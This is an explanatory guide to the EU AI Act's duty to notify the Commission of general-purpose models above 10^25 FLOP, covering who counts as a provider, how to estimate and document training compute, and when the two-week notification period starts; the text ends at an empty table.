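# Notifying the European Commission of AI models that reach 10^25 FLOP of training compute

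## What the notification duty is and whom it binds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The original plan covered only applications of AI. According to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022 led lawmakers to also cover the large language models underlying those applications. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, added a chapter on such models (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

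That chapter requires a company that develops one of the largest models to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model's training computation reaches a set amount, or after it becomes known that it will. The second trigger matters most in practice because developers book computing capacity in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training starts.

The duty concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. The statutory definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic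 steps a computer performs, and training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about 10^23 of them. The rule has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech or only model the weather falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, and developers of such narrow models have nothing to notify, however much compute they use.

The Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm (to public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example) that can spread at scale. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its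 cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for a general-purpose model. Cumulative training compute is roughly all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the companies and receives the notifications. Only the Commission, not national authorities, enforces these rules. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers, including fines, since 2 August 2026.

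### Article 52(1), clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the wording in force, which states the whole duty in two sentences. A third sentence lets the Commission act if the provider fails to notify.

The notification duty in Article 52 applies when a general-purpose AI model meets "the condition referred to in Article 51 ...", which is that it has high-impact capabilities. These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The 10^25 figure appears in Article 51(2), not Article 52, as the threshold above which a model is presumed to have such capabilities.

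When a model meets the condition, "the relevant provider" must notify the European Commission. The Commission explains in an FAQ for companies that the chapter puts duties only on providers. The cloud company that rents out the chips and the customers who later use the model therefore have no duties under Article 52.

The provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". Two weeks is the outer limit, so on a plain reading, a company that finishes its compute estimate and signs it off on day two shouldn't wait until day fourteen to notify. Article 52 doesn't specify how many days within that period count as delay, and the Commission seems very unlikely to pursue a provider for notifying on day nine, but a provider that plans on always having the full two weeks is misreading the text.

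The period can start when the requirement "is met" or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For a compute threshold, the first event is the moment in training when the running total passes 10^25 FLOP. The second can come months earlier, when the company settles how much compute the run will use. The article joins the two with "or" and does not expressly say which one counts when both occur, as they normally do. But if a company could wait for the later event, the earlier one would never matter, so the earlier one must start the period. The article also does not say who has to know. The FAQ refers to the provider's knowledge, while the European Commission guidelines extend this to what the provider can reasonably foresee.

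The notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". A provider that notifies before training can't demonstrate this yet, so the guidelines ask for the estimated compute and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that the provider has not notified, it may designate the model, that is, classify it by its own decision. Article 52 requires the provider to inform the Commission, but not to obtain a licence or wait for an answer before training.

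The reason for such an early start is in recital 112, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals help with interpretation but impose no duties of their own. According to recital 112 (reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX in *Recital 112*, 2024), training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute up front, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Compute is the only relevant quantity that a company has to decide on in advance, because it has to pay for it. A developer can forecast capabilities, such as benchmark scores, but can't measure them until there is a model to test.

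The lawmakers wanted the information so that the AI Office could anticipate which systemic-risk models are about to reach the market and providers could start talking to the Office early. They considered early notice especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, since safety measures may be harder to put in place after the release. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't do much to change or withdraw them, as it could with a model that runs only on its own servers.

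### A test of capability that runs on compute

Under Article 51(1)(a), which the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out, a model is a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) requires the provider of any model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) to notify the Commission.

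The legal condition is capability, and the Act accepts training compute as evidence of it. A provider above the threshold may therefore argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't belong in the tier. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP and makes no presumption below that figure.

Suppose better data or algorithms let a developer train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, that matches the best models on every test anyone runs. Does the developer have to notify the Commission?

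There is a decent argument from the wording of Article 52(1) that the notification duty can also apply to models below 10^25 FLOP. The article refers to the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a) but not to the compute presumption in Article 51(2). The European Commission's plain-language account, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, supports this reading. It says providers must notify "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", with no mention of FLOP.

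The guidelines state the opposite in footnotes 6 and 7, according to which only two things trigger the duty at present. The first is reaching the 10^25 threshold. The second is modifying another company's systemic-risk model heavily enough to become the provider of the result, which as a rule means using more than a third of the original model's training compute. Both footnotes apply only "in the absence of a delegated act", meaning a legal act by which the Commission adjusts the thresholds or adds benchmarks. Footnote 6 contains two errors in the text of 18 July 2025. It places the threshold in Article 52(1) instead of Article 51(2), and it cites paragraph 60 for the modification rule, which is in paragraphs 63 and 64.

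Recital 112 gives the footnotes some support, because it ties advance notice to "the requirements that lead to the presumption", and the only presumption in Article 51 is the one about compute. A practical argument also supports them. Until the Commission sets the benchmarks, a company can't identify the day its model became one of the most advanced, so it can't tell when the two-week limit starts. Those benchmarks may be some way off. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays an internal Commission note, reports that the Commission has given systemic-risk criteria a lower priority.

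In practice, the developer of the 8 × 10^24 model doesn't have to notify. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify, or to comply with the safety and security obligations, unless it has designated their model. Designation allows the Commission to apply these obligations to a strong model that used little compute. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts who took up their role in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The criteria for designation are in Annex XIII of the Act and, according to an earlier European Commission Q&A, include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. A provider takes on the systemic-risk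 obligations from the moment it learns that the Commission has designated its model.

The guidelines containing the two footnotes don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed in the guidelines to basing its enforcement on them, and no other authority enforces this chapter. The remaining risk in relying on the footnotes is that the Court one day reads Article 52(1) literally, or that the Commission revises its own reading, which it has reserved the right to do as technology and the market change. That risk seems negligible for a middling model at 10^24 FLOP, but the provider of a model just under the 10^25 threshold that outperforms most models above it would lose little by contacting the AI Office anyway.

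As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's online text of Article 51 showed that figure in late November, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, didn't change Article 51 or Article 52. But the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The internal note that LexisNexis summarised in February 2026 listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission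 still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission can amend the figure without a new law, because Article 51(3) lets it do so by delegated act and requires it to when the state of the art makes that necessary. Until such an act applies, a company planning a training run at 2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify, even if it expects the review to raise the threshold.

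### Who the provider is

A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. Because one organisation may pay for a model, another train it and a third host it, the European Commission guidelines give examples of who counts as the provider.

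If company A commissions a model from company B and puts it on the market, A is the provider. A must notify the Commission even if B ran all the training hardware and holds the only reliable record of the compute. A should therefore secure a contractual right to those figures and get them before training starts. If the contract leaves it unclear who was in charge of development, the Commission assesses each case separately, with contractual relations as one factor.

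If A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that C runs, A is again the provider, and hosting the files doesn't make C one. When several organisations build a model together and the consortium places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Partners in a project near 10^25 FLOP would benefit from agreeing early on who the provider is, because the two-week limit for notifying the Commission leaves little time to settle it.

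The notification duty does not bind those who only use a model. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market is not that model's provider and doesn't have to check whether the model complies with the Act.

The other half of the definition is placing on the market, which means the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Under the Commission's broad reading, a company does this when it first offers the model there through a programming interface, a cloud service, a software library or a public download, copies it onto a customer's own machines, or builds it into a chatbot or mobile app. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A lab that never releases its strongest model but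 runs a European service on it may therefore have placed that model on the market. The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research and development.

The notification duty is better read as covering a company that is developing a model it means to offer in the EU. Read strictly, the definition of a provider covers a company only once it has placed a model on the market, so nobody could ever owe an advance notification and half of Article 52(1) would have no effect. The lawmakers plainly meant otherwise, since recital 112 describes the notification as valuable for anticipating the placing on the market. In its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the European Commission likewise asks for notice of models "to be placed on the EU market".

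### Companies outside the EU and open-source developers

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American or Chinese lab that offers API access to European customers therefore has the same duty as a lab in Paris.

Supplying a model through an intermediary can also count as placing it on the EU market. Suppose a lab outside the EU provides a model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. The European Commission guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market at that point, and the lab as its provider, unless the lab has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the company that brought the product to Europe becomes the provider of the model. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, that company would presumably have to notify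 the Commission, even though it might not know how much compute the lab had used.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm established in the EU. The European Commission confirms in its filing instructions that the representative may submit the notification on the provider's behalf. The provider must appoint the representative before it places the model on the market, but the notification may be due before training begins, perhaps a year earlier. A provider that doesn't yet have a representative must still notify on time.

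The notification duty also applies to providers of open-source models. The Act exempts providers from some other duties if they release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. They don't have to draw up technical documentation for the authorities, prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. These exemptions don't cover the notification duty in Article 52, and they no longer apply once a model is a systemic-risk model. The European Commission states in its FAQ that providers of open-source systemic-risk models must notify. Offering a model for free doesn't by itself remove the duty, because supply free of charge can still be commercial supply under the Act. A foreign developer who plans to publish the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission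 and appoint a representative before the release.

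## Estimating a model's training compute

A provider has to work out its model's training compute itself. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission explains what to count and how to calculate it.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training".

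Under recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative training compute includes the compute used for all activities before deployment that are intended to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That includes any compute that directly updates the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. The Commission didn't try to list everything that counts, because training methods change too quickly.

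This total can be larger than the figure a company calculated to check whether its model was a general-purpose model, because the 10^23 rule of thumb counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. To reuse that figure for the 10^25 threshold, the company would need to add the other compute included in this total.

### Counting from the hardware

A provider can multiply the number of chips by how long they run and how fast they work:

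C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the duration in seconds. H is the peak number of operations one chip can perform per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve.

Suppose a company plans to run 8,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, which is the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so:

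C = 8,000 × 5,184,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The cluster performs about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so the training run reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold around day 37, with more than three weeks of training left.

The company knows N and H once it has booked the chips, but it has to forecast L and U. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation for language models. It is one of six external studies that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, released to inform the implementation of the Act, and it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's views. In this example, the run would stay below the threshold only if utilisation fell below about 24%, so the company can be fairly confident before training starts that the run will reach the threshold.

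U is the share of peak speed at which the chips run. It is easy to get wrong because monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip works at 40% of its peak speed.

H depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster at lower precision. According to Erben and colleagues, a chip's peak speed is typically twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the company in the example would cross the threshold after about 18 days if it switched to 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. Counting operations equally seems fair, since Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations at different precisions are almost equally capable.

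If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, the provider uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about a model's design. But it counts everything that ran on the chips, including work the provider is allowed to leave out. It also misses work done on other companies' chips, such as generating synthetic data through another developer's API.

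### Counting from the architecture

A provider can also count the operations from the model's design. Training consists of a long series of full passes. Each has a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which determines how to adjust the parameters. The compute is the number of passes multiplied by the number of operations in each. For many language models this shortens to:

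C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion.

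The Commission offers the short formula only for some large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has a trillion parameters in total, uses 50 billion of them on each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. P should be the 50 billion active parameters, because the estimate should reflect the operations the chips actually perform. The formula then gives 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. Using the total would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold.

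The wording of the guidelines could mislead a developer here. In the AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, P meant the parameters active in each forward pass, so the formula worked for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. In the final version, P means all the parameters, and the formula covers only dense models. The developer of a mixture-of-experts model therefore has to multiply the number of passes by the operations per pass, which gives roughly the same result as using the active parameters in the formula. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting only active parameters.

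The short formula is also less accurate when the training texts are very long. Language models relate each token to the others in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer, and the formula leaves this compute out. The omission made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation's 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They advise using a more detailed formula if training happens mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

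The Commission's test for when the short formula is safe appears to contain a mistake. Footnote 13 of the guidelines requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens, so a model with a billion parameters would pass even with an input of a hundred million tokens. The Commission cites the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but that paper compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is usually in the thousands or low tens of thousands. For a width of 10,000, the limit would be around 120,000 tokens, close to what Erben and colleagues advise.

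A provider may use either method. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that providers report both estimates and that the regulator use the mean. Their main text recommends the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean, but for a gap of 1.4 times the choice changes the result by only about 1%. The Commission didn't adopt the proposal. A provider near the threshold should probably still calculate both, because a large gap may mean that one estimate is missing something.

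### What to add to the main training run

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider has to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training.

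Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They argue that developers can reuse this data for any number of models, as they can human-written text, and that an auditor can't reliably tell which model produced it. They also want the rules to treat companies that generate their data the same as companies that buy it. These points are reasonable, but, as they acknowledge, recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation, and the Commission could hardly have ignored that.

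A company that buys a dataset may not know the size of the model that generated it or how many samples the seller discarded. The AI Office proposed in its draft that providers could use reasonable estimates in such cases, and the final guidelines also allow approximations where precise information isn't available.

Providers must also count the compute used to produce any existing weights (the bulk of a model's parameters) that they build into a model, such as when they merge several models or start training from an older one. Without this rule, a provider could reset its count to zero by renaming a half-trained model.

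The Commission doesn't explain how to count compute when merged models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, makes two specialised versions of it with another 1 × 10^24 FLOP each, and merges them. The total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the base model counts once and 1.4 × 10^25 if it counts twice. Erben and colleagues would count it once, which is surely right, since the developer performed those operations only once.

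Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about how to count compute for models assembled from independently trained ones. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture-of-experts model, their default is to count only the largest of the ten, on the grounds that the combination mostly draws on existing capabilities. The Commission's rule counts all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

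Providers must also count compute used for safety training, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission has no exemption for it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes exempting activities that developers undertake only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage them. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety training and capability training are hard to separate, and the same technique can serve both purposes.

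### What a provider may leave out

The Commission lists six kinds of compute that providers needn't count, and notes that the list may change as the technology does.

One exclusion is the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish such data from other public material. This makes sense for a company that collects text from the web, some of which will have come from a chatbot. Read literally, the exclusion also covers a company that generated the data itself and then published it, where it makes much less sense.

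Providers may also leave out compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because these measure the model without improving it. If a provider later trains the model on the outputs of those tests, the compute used for them should count as synthetic data generation.

Compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments is exempt if the only benefit is what people learned from the work. Erben and colleagues also regard such work as a contribution to the field rather than to one model. It would also be very hard to divide a research programme's compute among all the models that benefited from it. But an experiment is not exempt if the developer keeps its weights or data and builds on them.

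The estimate also excludes calculations repeated to save memory. The backward pass needs activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and calculate them again later. The repeated work doesn't change what the model learns, but it can amount to an extra forward pass, which would add a third to the operations. The formula 6 · P · D already leaves this work out, but a provider using the hardware method has to exclude it from U.

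The remaining two exclusions are less straightforward. One covers the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's outputs, and value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going. The other covers the training of parent models in distillation. The Commission gives no reason for either. Erben and colleagues suggest that auxiliary models are excluded because nobody knows how to measure how much the compute used to train them adds to the main model's capability.

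### Distillation

In distillation, a developer uses a large "parent" or "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". The student can be much stronger than would be expected from its own training compute, so this exclusion matters more than the others.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* favours counting the teacher's training compute towards the student's, and cites a 2025 Commission document in support. The Commission's July guidelines exclude the teacher's compute, so a company could train a very capable student and stay well below the threshold. But if it were included, every student of a teacher that took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold, even a tiny one that runs on a phone and can't do very much. The Commission's rule seems better for a presumption, especially as the Commission can still designate an unusually strong student.

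The exclusion covers training the parent but not running it. Under the general rule, forward passes of the parent that help to train the student should count. Erben and colleagues take the same view of a teacher that stays fixed while the student trains.

This can make a large difference. For example, training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose its teacher uses 500 billion parameters per token. If the teacher generates a trillion tokens of training text, that adds 1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total of 4 × 10^24 is far below the threshold. In another common form of distillation, the teacher processes all the student's training text and supplies probabilities for each next token. For 10 trillion tokens, this takes 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even without counting the teacher's training.

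A developer may also create the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what is left. The student then contains the teacher's weights, so the teacher's training compute should count toward the student's total under the rule on reused weights.

The guidelines say the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This probably means that the provider doesn't have to count the same training twice. It can't be taken literally, because compute that directly updates the model's parameters always counts. A literal reading would let a company spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model, train it a little further on its own outputs, and then exclude the original training as that of a parent model.

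### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, called "rollouts", that a program or another model scores. The compute used for the parameter updates that follow clearly counts towards the model's training compute. The guidelines don't mention rollouts, but the better interpretation is that the compute used to generate them counts too.

Rollouts closely resemble the generation of non-public synthetic data, because they are forward passes that produce training material that isn't public. The rule on discarded samples then covers the attempts the developer doesn't use. The model learns from the rollouts' scores, so rollouts do more than test the model as an evaluation would, although a provider might argue otherwise. Erben and colleagues would include any computation that creates training inputs specific to the model's current state, and they give reinforcement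 learning as an example.

Leaving out rollouts could greatly understate the total. Erben and colleagues discuss AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so more than 99% of the compute went into generating the games. The share is smaller for a language model that writes its answers without a search like AlphaGo Zero's. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, rollouts make up a quarter of the total, because generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on only one token in four, rollouts make up more than half.

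The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run one to produce scores. Since the scores help improve the main model, this compute probably counts under the general rule. A cautious provider would include it and record that it did.

### A model close to the threshold

These additions determine whether a model reaches 10^25 FLOP when its pre-training alone falls just short. Suppose a company pre-trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It had already used another model of the same size to generate 4 trillion tokens of synthetic data, including tokens that the company discarded. After pre-training, the new model generates a trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and trains on half of them.

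| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 1.03 × 10^25 |

Pre-training alone stays below the threshold, but the total is above it.

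If the company published its synthetic data, it could arguably subtract 8 × 10^23 FLOP and report 9.5 × 10^24 without changing the model. Relying on this exclusion would be risky, because the Commission's reason for it doesn't fit a company that knows where its data came from.

A proposal by Erben and colleagues would also change the result. To reduce paperwork, it would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. Here, everything except pre-training makes up about 13%, so the company could count only the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP from pre-training, which is below the threshold. The Commission has no such rule, and a provider that knows about the extra compute has to add it.

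Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored in most cases. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, they estimate that one method of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original training. In its draft of April 2025, the AI Office still described pre-training as the "vast majority" of the total and proposed that providers estimate only pre-training compute in advance. In the final guidelines, the Commission asks for the cumulative amount instead.

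DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model from January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. About 20% of its compute went into post-training, according to Erben and colleagues, who write that they probably wouldn't have expected such a shift a year earlier. At that share, a model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025 and are too old to guide a training run in late 2026, so a provider should use the numbers in its own training plan.

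### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The AI Office was much stricter in its draft, presuming approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission says it allows the wider margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete.

For the company whose estimate is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin runs from about 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.34 × 10^25. The company can't use the lower end to claim that its model is below the threshold, because the Commission compares the estimate itself with the threshold. The margin only describes how accurate the estimate has to be.

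Likewise, an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 counts as below the threshold, although the true amount could be as high as 1.24 × 10^25. The true amount could exceed the threshold whenever the estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24. A provider in this range has to monitor its compute closely during and after training, and it would be wise to improve the estimate where it can.

The 30% margin leaves some room for abuse. A provider that expects to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and its real estimate would still be within 30% of the reported figure. But the reported figure would hardly be the provider's best judgement. The margin exists for honest uncertainty, so the provider should report the amount it considers most likely.

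If the two methods disagree, the company needs to find the cause before it settles on a number. Suppose the architecture method gives 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10^25, which is the average gap that Erben and colleagues found. The geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. But the gap may come from recomputed activations in the hardware figure, which would support the lower estimate, or from rollouts missing from the architecture figure, which would support the higher one.

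Providers must document their assumptions, including their method and the uncertainties, but the Commission doesn't prescribe a format. For the hardware method, a useful record would contain the number and type of chips, the running time, the number format and peak speed, and the basis for the utilisation forecast. For the architecture method, it would contain the total and active parameters, the number of tokens including repeats, and the typical length of the training texts. Erben and colleagues recommend recording much of this separately for each phase of training.

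The record should also list what the provider left out and why, especially where the guidelines are unclear, as with the scoring of rollouts. For synthetic data, it should include the size of the generating model and the number of discarded samples. Providers should start logging this number early, because they may have no other reason to keep it and could find it hard to reconstruct later.

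## Deciding when a planned training run must be notified

A company that expects to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, so it needs to know which day the two weeks start. If training has already passed the threshold, the training logs show the date. For a planned run, the period starts when "it becomes known that it will be met", and a company usually learns this gradually, over months of budgeting and design work.

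### How sure the company has to be

Under paragraphs 30 and 31 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate the total compute it will use for a model, including post-training, before it starts the large pre-training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute in case the model crosses the threshold later.

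Companies often do smaller experimental runs before the large one, and the Commission doesn't ask for an estimate before those.

Paragraph 31 also requires less certainty than the Act does. Under Article 52(1), the period starts when it becomes "known" that the model "will" meet the threshold. Under paragraph 31, a notification may be due once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet it. A company may therefore have to notify even if it never did the calculation, and even if the run might still fall short. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the money will run out halfway. It doesn't strictly know that the model will reach the threshold, but the model is reasonably likely to do so.

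There is a good case for reading the Act literally. The lawmakers used "reasonably foreseeable" in the definition of systemic risk, so they could have used it in Article 52 if they had wanted foreseeability to be enough. Because the Commission can fine a company for failing to notify, the company should be able to tell from the law itself, rather than from non-binding guidelines, when it is in breach. The Commission also used the stricter word "know" in its plain-language account of its enforcement powers.

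The Commission relies mainly on recital 112, which DATUREX reprints. The recital's phrase "are able to know" covers what a company could work out before training ends, whether or not it does so. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could delay notification by not calculating its training compute. No training run is certain to finish, so if "will" meant certainty, a company could wait until shortly before the model crossed the threshold, and the AI Office would lose the early warning that lawmakers wanted it to have.

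The recital strongly supports the Commission's view on what a company could have worked out, but gives weaker support for its "reasonably likely" standard. A court would probably accept that a company knows its model will reach the threshold once it has settled on a plan to train that far, despite the usual risk of failure. A court seems less likely to accept a duty to notify a run that has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the threshold.

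The Commission doesn't say how likely "reasonably likely" is, but its procedure suggests that notification depends on the most likely amount of compute. A provider has to notify if its estimate meets the threshold and otherwise has to monitor.

Optional extensions make it harder to determine when a company must notify. Suppose a company plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP and to extend the run to 1.3 × 10^25 if the early results are good. If it has set aside the chips for the extension and expects to use them, it should notify before training starts. If it doesn't know whether it will extend the run, it can probably wait until it decides.

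### What changed after the 2025 consultation

The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft did not include the foreseeability test. Under that draft, providers would have estimated only their pre-training compute in advance, because they might not yet know how much compute they would use later.

The switch to the cumulative total can change the date of a notification by months. If a model needed 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 1.03 × 10^25 in total, the company could have started pre-training without notifying under the draft, and waited until it could see that the later stages would take the model over the threshold. Under the final guidelines, it has to notify before pre-training if it can foresee those stages. The AI Office's original concern is still fair, because a company might not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until it has seen how good the pre-trained model is.

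The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, points out that notification may be due before training is complete and therefore before the model is on the market. It describes the draft as not covering notification in detail, which is a little unfair because the AI Office gave the timing its own heading there.

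Industry criticism in 2025 focused on the compute count. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, warned in its response to the consultation that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked that companies be exempted from tracking the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that synthetic datasets are rarely used in full in the final training data, and that isolating the compute for the part used is technically infeasible.

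These complaints are about what to count, but they also matter for early notice, because a company that can't measure its synthetic-data compute afterwards can hardly forecast it. The Commission kept synthetic data in the count and relies on approximations and a 30% error margin to make forecasts possible.

### Which event starts the two weeks

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines name an event that starts the period. Suppose the company that plans to run 8,000 chips for 60 days has the following timetable for 2026:

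| Date | Event |
|---|---|
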